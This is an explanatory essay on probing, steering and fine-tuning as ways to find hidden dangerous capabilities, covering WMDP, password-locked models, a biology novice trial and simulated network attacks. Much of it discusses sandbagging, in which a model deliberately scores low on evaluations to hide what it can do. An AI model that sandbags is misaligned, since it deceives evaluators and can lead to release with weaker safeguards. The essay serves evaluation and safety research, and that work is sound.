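# Internal probing and fine-tuning as tests for hidden dangerous capabilities in AI models

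## What the two tests are and what they look for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), developers widely use them to trigger safety plans, so a model that scores low may be released with fewer safeguards than one that scores high.

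The more serious mistake is therefore a score that is too low. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false negative, meaning that the dangerous capability exists but the evaluators miss it. Evaluators have two main ways to find capabilities they might otherwise miss. One is fine-tuning elicitation, in which they train the model further on the task and measure how well it then performs. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. The other is to leave the model unchanged and look for signs of the capability in the numbers it computes while processing text. Probing is the most common of these internal methods.

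### What a score of 26% can mean

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 four-option questions and gets 26% right. Guessing gives 25% on average, and luck moves a guesser's score by a point or two in either direction. The model may lack the knowledge, but at least three other kinds of model could get the same score.

One reason a model can score low is that it refuses to answer. Developers train most commercial models to decline harmful requests, and a refusal earns no marks. A model that declined 60% of the questions and answered 65% of the rest correctly would score 26%. This case is the easiest to catch, since anyone who reads the replies will see the refusals.

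Another is a model that is sandbagging, meaning that it performs below its true ability during an evaluation. The word comes from competitive sport, where a player hides their real level to gain an advantage later. A crude sandbagger that picked a wrong option every time would give itself away, because a score far below 25% requires knowing which options to avoid. A model that picks the right answer about as often as a weak model does leaves no such trace. Nor does sandbagging need a scheming model behind it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could instil it by accident, for instance by training a model out of open refusals in a way that leaves it quietly underperforming instead. A dishonest developer could also do it on purpose, and Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare that case to Volkswagen's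 concealment of its cars' emissions. (Some researchers also use the word for a model that holds back effort on safety research, a separate problem that *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes from hiding a dangerous capability.)

The remaining possibility is that the model has been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. If unlearning worked, the low score is accurate. But Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which such methods only hid the capability, and users could often still recover it with a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat a model's safeguards.

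Another possible explanation is that the model isn't hiding anything and the evaluators worded their prompts badly, since language models are sensitive to wording.

These cases call for different decisions. If the knowledge is missing, someone has to supply it before the model becomes dangerous in that respect. If the capability is latent, someone may bring it out after release with a better prompt or a little training. The score of 26% doesn't distinguish the two cases, and asking the same questions again in the same way won't either.

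### What happens inside a model, and where each test intervenes

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer updates the list. They are set during training and don't change when the model is used. The activations are the numbers that pass between layers, and the model computes them anew for each input. A model with seven billion weights typically has about four thousand activations per token at each of some thirty layers. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and these scores determine the output.

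Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators supply example prompts with good answers and adjust the weights until the model is more likely to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. This suits tasks where nobody can write a good answer but somebody can recognise one. If the model never produces a good answer, however, training has nothing to reward, a problem Greenblatt and colleagues encountered in their experiments.

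Either kind of training can update every weight in the model or use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which takes less compute. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* at a width of 16 contain about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many.

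A helpful-only model is a version of a model without the training that teaches it to refuse. Testing that version removes refusal as an explanation for a low score. It does little about sandbagging, and it can't restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed.

A probe leaves the weights untouched. It is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on the model's activations to predict some property. In the simplest case it computes

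*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Information that a probe can recover in this way is decodable.

A knowledge probe tests whether a model's activations contain the right answer to a question. A deception probe tests whether the activations look like those of a model that is being dishonest, whatever the question is about. Taylor and colleagues used deception probes to look for sandbagging. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used knowledge probes after unlearning because a model might keep hazardous knowledge and decline to give it. They trained a four-way classifier, with one output per answer option, on the model's activations for half of the test questions and checked it on the other half, layer by layer.

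Unlike probing, steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them at a chosen layer. If adding numbers associated with honest effort raised the model's score, that would be evidence of ability that ordinary prompting had missed. As with fine-tuning, the evaluator looks at changed behaviour, but steering, like probing, involves no training on the task.

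### Two questions to ask of either test

A test's sensitivity is how often it detects a capability when the capability is present. If ten models have a hidden capability and the test detects it in eight, its sensitivity on those ten is 80%.

Even a sensitive test can give a result that is hard to interpret. When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed a capability the model already had or taught it a new one. When a probe succeeds, the information is in the model's activations, but the model may never use it. A negative result is also ambiguous, because the probe may be poor or the fine-tuning may have used too few examples or bad ones.

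Researchers can't answer the first question by testing only ordinary models, because they don't know independently which of those models have the capability. They need models whose true ability they know in advance and a measure of hazardous knowledge that they can share openly.

### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A preprint has 4,157, which is why both figures are cited. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

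The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. Academics and technical consultants instead wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as what a person would need to learn first, a neighbouring topic, or one component of a larger process. The biology questions, for example, draw on published research about viruses and on the history of weapons programmes, and the cybersecurity questions ask about reading program code and using well-known tools. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team removed those that reviewers flagged as sensitive, then used some 122 of the removed biology questions as a private comparison. Both before and after unlearning, the two models that Li and colleagues tried scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones,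 which is decent evidence that the proxy tracks more hazardous knowledge, at least for those models.

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. They are more confident that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That seems too trusting of any model with a reason to score low, and they partly concede this by using probes.

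A model can also get many of the questions right without knowing the subject, which affects every later experiment that uses them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part, and *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct for 42% of questions. The 2024 paper also examined 172 biology questions that gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. For 39 of these questions, the model still chose correctly in every ordering when the researchers deleted the question and showed only the options. A rise from 25% to 40% after some intervention could therefore come entirely from better test-taking.

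O'Brien and colleagues addressed this with two stricter versions. One keeps the 868 biology questions that three other language models could not guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and no list of options, so the model can't compare the answers. It measures the probability the model gives each answer separately, corrected for length.

A model's score can also depend on how the evaluator collects its answers. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest logit as the model's choice, which yields an answer even when the model would have refused in writing. The version of *WMDP* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's evaluation library, has the model write out its chosen letter and calculates simple accuracy. A written refusal would probably count as a wrong answer there, because it contains no letter.

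### Models whose true ability is known

Sandbagging is hard to study outside controlled experiments because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, it can only be measured against the model's real capability, which may be unknown. The paper avoids this problem by first asking a model harmless questions in a plain setting, then asking them again after telling the model that they belong to a dangerous-capability evaluation. It counts only the questions the model answered correctly the first time, so any drop in accuracy is underperformance by construction.

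The more common solution is the password-locked model, which Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2024. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, so it could ask for a professional translation but not include a French dictionary. A capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who doesn't know which prompt brings it out.

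To build a model with a hidden capability, Greenblatt and colleagues put together two sets of training examples. In one, every prompt contains a password and the answers come from a strong model. In the other, the prompts have no password and the answers come from a much weaker model. After supervised fine-tuning on both sets, the model performs well when it sees the password and badly when it doesn't. For programming problems, they trained a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model to answer like Pythia-1B, a far smaller model, whenever the password was absent. They locked only harmless capabilities, such as programming and mathematics, so the experiment tests the elicitation method without anybody handling dangerous material.

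The password plays the part of an answer key. Researchers hide it from whoever runs the elicitation method, and afterwards compare three scores: locked, after elicitation, and with the password. The natural measure is the share of the gap that the method recovers,

(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a password-locked model scores 26% without the password and 66% with it, a method that raises its score to 56% without the password has recovered 30 of the 40 points, or 75%. The password must carry no hint about the task, or the gap would partly measure the hint. Taylor and colleagues had one team build sandbagging models for another team to detect. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some task by at least ten percentage points, and the gain had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. *Reference-Grafting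 Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) uses eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights.

It is uncertain how well a password-locked model represents real hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues list several differences. A password lock can be a simple rule, while a capability hidden for other reasons may depend on context in much more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained their strong models specifically on the task, so the good behaviour may be easier to elicit than it would be in an ordinary model. They also did not model a developer who actively tries to defeat fine-tuning. Most of these differences suggest that locked models are easier to unlock than models with real hidden capabilities, and Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about their own locked models.

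For comparison, researchers also need a model that really does lack the knowledge, to see whether a test reports a capability that isn't there. O'Brien and colleagues made such models by data filtering. They removed documents about dual-use biology from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained.

### What access each test needs

An outside evaluator can run only the tests that the developer's access arrangements allow. Charnock and colleagues divide these arrangements into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internals and lets them train the model on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the internals. The table applies this scheme to the procedures described above.

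| Procedure | What the evaluator must be able to do | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a helpful-only model | Send prompts to a version without refusal training | Black-box |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Train the model on the evaluator's own examples | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning with a custom objective | Decide what quantity the training optimises | White-box |
| Probing | Read activations | Grey-box |
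| Steering | Change activations while the model runs | White-box |

Both fine-tuning and probing therefore require more than chat access to the model, and both require data. Supervised fine-tuning requires good worked examples of the task, reinforcement learning requires a reliable way to grade answers, and a probe requires inputs with correct labels.

Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get only black-box access. Their time is also limited. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which leaves little time to design a training run or check a probe.

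An evaluator who has the model's weights can run both tests, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning already elicits hidden capability in that setting. When evaluators only have access through a developer's interface, the developer decides which tests they can run. It could let them upload training examples without showing them activations, or return activations without permitting training.

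## Knowing about a hazard and being able to carry it out

An evaluator who runs both tests on one model can get results that seem to conflict, because a probe and a training run measure different things. Someone who claims that a model "has" a dangerous capability may mean any of four conditions:

1. The relevant information is decodable from the model's activations.
2. The model can state the information when asked.
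3. The model can use it on a problem it has not met before.
4. The model can complete a long task that depends on it, step after step, at a useful rate of success. This is an executable capability.

### The four conditions in chess

Chess is a harmless example, and anyone who knows the rules can check the answers. Suppose a small language model is trained only on games written as lists of moves. To test whether the board position is decodable, a researcher stops the model partway through a game, trains a probe to predict which piece stands on a given square, and checks the probe on games it was not trained on. The probe may well succeed, since knowing where the pieces are helps the model predict the next move. But if the researcher asks the model where the white queen is, it can't answer, because it has only learned to produce moves.

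An ordinary chatbot can explain that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, and that players may not leave their own king in check. Suppose a researcher then sets up a new position in which a knight stands directly between its king and an enemy rook, and asks for the knight's legal moves. The knight has none, because any move would expose the king. A model that lists the usual L-shaped moves can state the rule about check but has failed to apply it.

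A better model might solve a hundred such chess positions and still be unable to play a full game. Forty moves in, it loses track of a captured bishop and tries to move it. Evaluators can test for this by having the model play whole games and counting an illegal move as a loss.

Each condition is usually harder to meet than the one before, but a model can sometimes meet a later one without meeting an earlier one. The model trained on game records may play legal chess without being able to state any of the rules, much as people speak their first language without being able to explain its grammar. A model may also complete a long task using information it lacked at the start, if it can look things up or run experiments.

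### How errors compound

Much of the gap between using knowledge once and completing a long task comes from errors compounding across steps. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, failures are independent, and no failure can be repaired. The chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. With 20 steps, a model that is 90% reliable per step finishes 12% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 82% of the time. To have an even chance, a model needs to be about 96.6% reliable per step. Two models with fairly similar accuracy on single questions can therefore have very different completion rates on a long task.

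Error correction changes this a lot. Suppose the model notices a failed step with probability *d* and can then retry it once. Its chance of getting through the step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*. With unlimited retries, the chance is *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*d*). The table gives the chance of finishing 20 steps when *p* is 90%.

| Share of failures the model notices | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
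|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 32% | 34% |
| 90% | 68% | 80% |
| All | 82% | 100% |

A model that notices only half its failures gains almost nothing from extra retries, because the unnoticed failures still make the task fail. Failures are easier to notice in some kinds of work than in others. A program that crashes usually produces an error message at once, while a mistake in a laboratory may not show for days. Some mistakes also prevent a second try, for instance by using up the material or setting off an alarm.

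The formula also treats all steps as equally hard, but real steps vary in difficulty. If one step is beyond the model, the model will always fail the whole task, however well it does the rest. But someone who can easily repeat the entire task doesn't need a reliable model. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 73% chance of at least one success.

### A laboratory trial with novices

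In biology a model can't do the physical work, so the practical question is whether it enables people to complete work they couldn't complete without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public randomised trial of this for novices in dual-use synthetic biology. Of the 153 participants, all with minimal laboratory experience, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. They had eight weeks in a laboratory to work, without human guidance, on five tasks that together modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

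Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI access multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

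The partial results, however, favored the AI group. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group got that far. More of them also succeeded at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance). Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the comparison group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably gave some help, but the trial could not measure precisely how much.

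The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the DNA assembly task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, which corresponds to a low value of *d* in the table above. Model errors may not be the only reason the help was limited. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

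The models are also old. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, but nobody had fine-tuned them for this work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. OpenAI sought that kind of estimate when it fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models for misuse. The trial is decent evidence that in mid-2025, models with high scores on biology benchmarks did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show how much a 2026 model could help a novice, let alone a trained biologist.

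### A simulated attack on a company network

In computer security the model can carry out every step itself, so evaluators can test directly whether it can execute an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones for such tests. A model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to gain full control of it. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

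Under the simple formula, three successes in ten attempts correspond to a reliability of about 96.3% per step. The formula fits only loosely, because it predicts that the seven failed attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, whereas the reported average implies that they completed nearly 18. Either the early steps were easier or some later ones were much harder, and both are plausible for a real attack.

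Progress after that was quick. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the formula, going from 3 to 6 successes only requires raising reliability per step from 96.3% to 98.4%. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models (CAISI, 2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

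The Last Ones is an easy target in one important respect, because its network had no active defenders and a model could set off alerts and correct its errors without penalty. AISI has since built a harder target. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

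These runs still don't amount to a break-in at a real, defended company. The models ran without the safeguards that apply to public users. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching the network or responding to alarms, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) nevertheless quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair as a description of the models' skill, since AISI notes that larger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results. It is less clear that the models would do at least as well against a security team looking for the intruder.

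The Zero Energy result, compared with a test of single skills, shows that models can perform similarly on short problems and very differently on a long one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on individual network-attack challenges and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. On Zero Energy, one model failed every time and the other succeeded every time it finished. The two organisations used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but compounding would produce this pattern. Irregular also reports no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, so targets described as "hardened" vary in difficulty.

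### What each test measures

A knowledge probe measures whether information is decodable and nothing beyond that. A deception probe measures none of the four conditions.

A multiple-choice test after fine-tuning comes close to measuring whether the model can state the information, but it is easier because the model only has to recognise the right answer among four. A model that would write nonsense unaided may still pick correctly. If the questions are new and require a calculation or an inference, the test also measures whether the model can apply the information to a new problem, at least over a step or two. It is a poor measure of ability on long tasks. Training a model to choose between A, B, C and D gives it no practice at planning, using tools or noticing its own mistakes, so a low score on a long task after such training would not be surprising, and a high score on the questions doesn't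 predict a high score on the task.

In an agentic test, the model uses tools over many steps. When run after fine-tuning, the test measures what the model can carry out, but only on that task and within the evaluator's limits on time, tools and computing. Those limits can strongly affect the result. On The Last Ones, AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised their budget to 100 million tokens, and it expected further gains beyond that.

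The cause of a failure on an agentic test is also hard to identify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the record of steps alone can't show whether the model lacked a specific security skill or the ability to follow a long plan. If the skill is missing, someone has to teach it or do that step for the model, whereas better software around the model might make up for weak planning.

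Success on an agentic test also does not show that the model had the knowledge beforehand. In the Zero Energy runs, the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, so they produced some of the knowledge they needed during the run. A probe trained to detect those particular facts could not have found them at the start.

### Whether represented knowledge should count as a warning

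If a probe finds hazardous knowledge in a model that fails every long task, one reason to treat this as a warning is that the ability to carry out the task may be easier to add than the knowledge. Software around the model, a larger budget or a competent person can all make up for weak execution, and none of them requires access to the hazardous information. Hong and colleagues point out that expert users can spot a wrong suggestion and ask better questions, so a model that did little for beginners might do more for a trained scientist.

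The gap can also be small. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on AISI's single-skill tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on AISI's longer network simulations. Its ability to finish long attacks was thus only about three months of progress behind its ability at separate skills, though AISI considers the simulation comparison the weaker evidence because it has few simulations.

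The first argument against this is that such knowledge is common. Any large model trained on public text will have absorbed a good deal of biology and computer security, so a warning that goes off for every such model can't help a developer decide which ones need stronger safeguards. Much of the same knowledge is available to anyone with a search engine, and the internet-only group in the laboratory trial did about as well as the AI group on the main outcome. Risk depends on what the model adds to what people can already find, and a decodable fact that the model never uses adds nothing.

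The case against treating knowledge as a sign of practical capability is stronger in biology than in computer security. Biological work depends on manual skill, materials and slow feedback, and a model's knowledge is a poor predictor of what a user can finish, at least on the evidence from mid-2025. In computer security, a model can act alone and see its mistakes within seconds, and within months models went from completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps to repeatedly completing whole attacks. In both fields, finding that a model has hazardous knowledge is a good reason to run the more expensive test of the whole task. Developers should be slower to assume that a failure on that test will last in computer security, particularly before releasing weights that they can't recall.

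## What a probe's success or failure shows

Even the limited finding that information is decodable needs careful interpretation. A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge, or score badly even when the model has that knowledge.

### How a probing study works

A researcher who wants a linear probe, *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), to detect some property chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimise

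−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²,

where the sum runs over the labelled examples, and *y* is 1 if an example has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the sample.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests, using 450 labelled prompts from XSTest. The safe prompts in this public test set deliberately contain alarming words. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos ran each prompt through the model, averaged the activations of the last eight tokens at each layer, put the activations on a common scale and fitted the probe. The prompts fell into eight groups by type. Tsatsos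 tested on each group in turn after training on the other seven, so each probe was tested on a type of prompt absent from its training data.

Researchers must also choose the layer using the training data. Suppose they test a probe at each of a model's 32 layers on 100 yes-or-no questions. A probe at chance level will usually score within about five points of 50%, but the best of 32 independent probes like this will score around 60%. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best layer's test score still overstates the probe's accuracy.

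### When the probe does the work itself

A linear probe on one layer of a model with 4,096 activations per token has 4,097 parameters, one weight per activation plus a bias. With 400 training examples, fitting every label exactly means solving 400 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, which is possible for any set of labels unless some examples are exact combinations of others. The probe could therefore get 100% on its training examples even if a researcher assigned the labels by coin toss. It would get about 50% on new examples, so only accuracy on held-out data is informative.

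Held-out data can mislead too, if the test examples overlap with the training examples. If the word "table" appears in both sets, a probe for parts of speech can label it correctly by memorising that it is a noun. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this problem in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe gets 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, memorising could explain most of its success. In a test of hazardous knowledge, near-duplicate questions in the training and test sets would cause the same problem.

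Another useful comparison is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still depend on the input tokens, so a probe trained on them can sometimes classify inputs well even though the network has learned nothing. Only the improvement in probe accuracy over this untrained network is evidence of something the model learned.

Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, acknowledge the general objection that probing can't separate information in the activations from information the classifier learned. They get around it by comparing models. If researchers train the same kind of probe on two models with activations of the same size, a difference in score probably comes from the models. They removed more and more weights from several language models and found that, in most cases, probe scores for grammatical structure fell as the models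 got worse at predicting text.

Accuracy also doesn't show how hard the information was to extract. Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, measures this difficulty as the number of bits needed to send the 400 labels to someone who already has the activations. Each yes-or-no label takes one bit without a probe and −log₂ *q* bits with one, where *q* is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. That is 0.15 bits when *q* is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when *q* is 0.1. The sender transmits the first 25 labels at one bit each, trains a probe on them, uses it to encode the next 25, retrains on all 50, and continues with blocks of 50, 100 and 200.

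Suppose the labels in the later blocks take an average of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits each. The total is 25 + 20 + 25 + 30 + 40 = 140 bits. For a second model the averages might be 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives 215 bits. Probes trained on all 400 examples might reach the same accuracy on both models, but the information is easier to extract from the first. Random labels would take about 400 bits or more, because memorising old labels doesn't help predict new ones.

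### When the wording gives the answer away

A probe can also succeed because the words of the input reveal the label. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier that sees only the text and comparing its performance with the probe's. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier that Tsatsos tried had an AUC of 0.728. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The probes reached between 0.878 and 0.931 on four base models, so they were using more than vocabulary.

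The advantage shrank on prompts from a different source. The text-only classifier reached 0.640 and the probes reached between 0.669 and 0.840. For one model, the confidence intervals overlapped. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new set.

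The study mainly tested whether a probe still works when the model changes. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model fine-tuned on text written by a stronger model, both trained from that base. The direction in activation space that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe responds only to movement along its weight vector *w*, so rotation into other directions doesn't affect it. If rotation were the only change and each class formed a round cloud of points, a 30° turn would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. On the four reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, in every case more than the angle predicted.

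An evaluator may therefore be able to reuse a probe after fine-tuning, at least in these model families, but it may raise more false alarms. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. The study also did not measure what any of the models could do. A probe for harmful requests classifies the question, and a model's activations can mark a question as dangerous even if the model cannot answer it.

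Text-only baselines don't always come so close to matching probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. But *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when a model writes out its answers, a simple baseline using ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes on the model's activations. It also reports that crude rules for marking answers correct can create an apparent probe signal that survives the usual transfer checks.

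### Whether the model uses the information

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use the information the probe finds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a probe can recover real structure without confirming the larger explanation proposed for it. It gives the example of a 2019 study in which researchers found different linguistic properties at different depths of a model and interpreted this as a sequence of processing stages. Later work found that token position, the stage of probe training and even the random seed complicated that account.

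To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In steering, they replace an activation vector *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction, often one that a probe found, and α sets the strength. In ablation, they remove the component of *h* along *v*, which means replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* if *v* has length one. If the model relies on that direction to answer biology questions, its biology score should fall.

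A drop in score after ablation doesn't by itself show that a model uses the information a probe found, since damage to the activations can hurt a model in many ways. Nikoulina and colleagues found that removing linguistic information from a language model made it worse at predicting words, and more so when the property was closely tied to the text. A researcher should therefore also remove a random direction of the same length and check that performance on unrelated tasks holds up. If a model hides a capability by scoring at chance, ablation can't meaningfully lower its score. Steering is more useful in that case because it could raise the score.

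Steering results can be ambiguous as well. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested probes and steering on one eight-billion-weight Llama model, for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They found directions mainly by logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates examples with and without the behaviour, and by difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the behaviour best on unfamiliar data, and difference of means steered best. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, perhaps because of how they had built the data. In two of the three cases, the best layers for steering also came well before the best layer for detection.

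One study measured the effect of steering in two ways. The first was to ask the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and see how far steering moved its answer, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the whole gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. The second was to have the steered model write a reply, which another model rated from 1 to 10. On real conversations labelled for high stakes, the strongest steering moved the model's judgement by 1.34 but raised the rating of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. Someone who looked only at the replies might have concluded that the steering direction did almost nothing. A failed attempt to bring out a capability by steering is therefore weak evidence that the capability is absent.

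### What a failed search leaves open

A probe that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the search may have missed information that is there.

A probe may fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or tokens. Bajwa and Poesio found that, out of 32 layers, the 12th was best for deception, the 19th for sycophancy and the 20th for high stakes. Their sycophantic and honest replies differed mostly in the last word, and probes that averaged over the whole reply did worst.

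The researcher may have misidentified the concept that the activations encode. Many studies assume that activations encode whether a statement is true, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that they mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned. If so, a false answer built from real associations can look almost the same inside the model as a true one. A truth probe might fail on such a model, or succeed for the wrong reason, and neither result would settle what virology the model has learned.

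The information may also be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose the property holds when exactly one of two features is present, and the model represents each feature along its own direction but doesn't represent the combination. If the four cases are equally common, no linear probe on those two directions can be more than 75% accurate. A more flexible probe could be, but it could also more easily learn the task by itself, so the controls would matter more.

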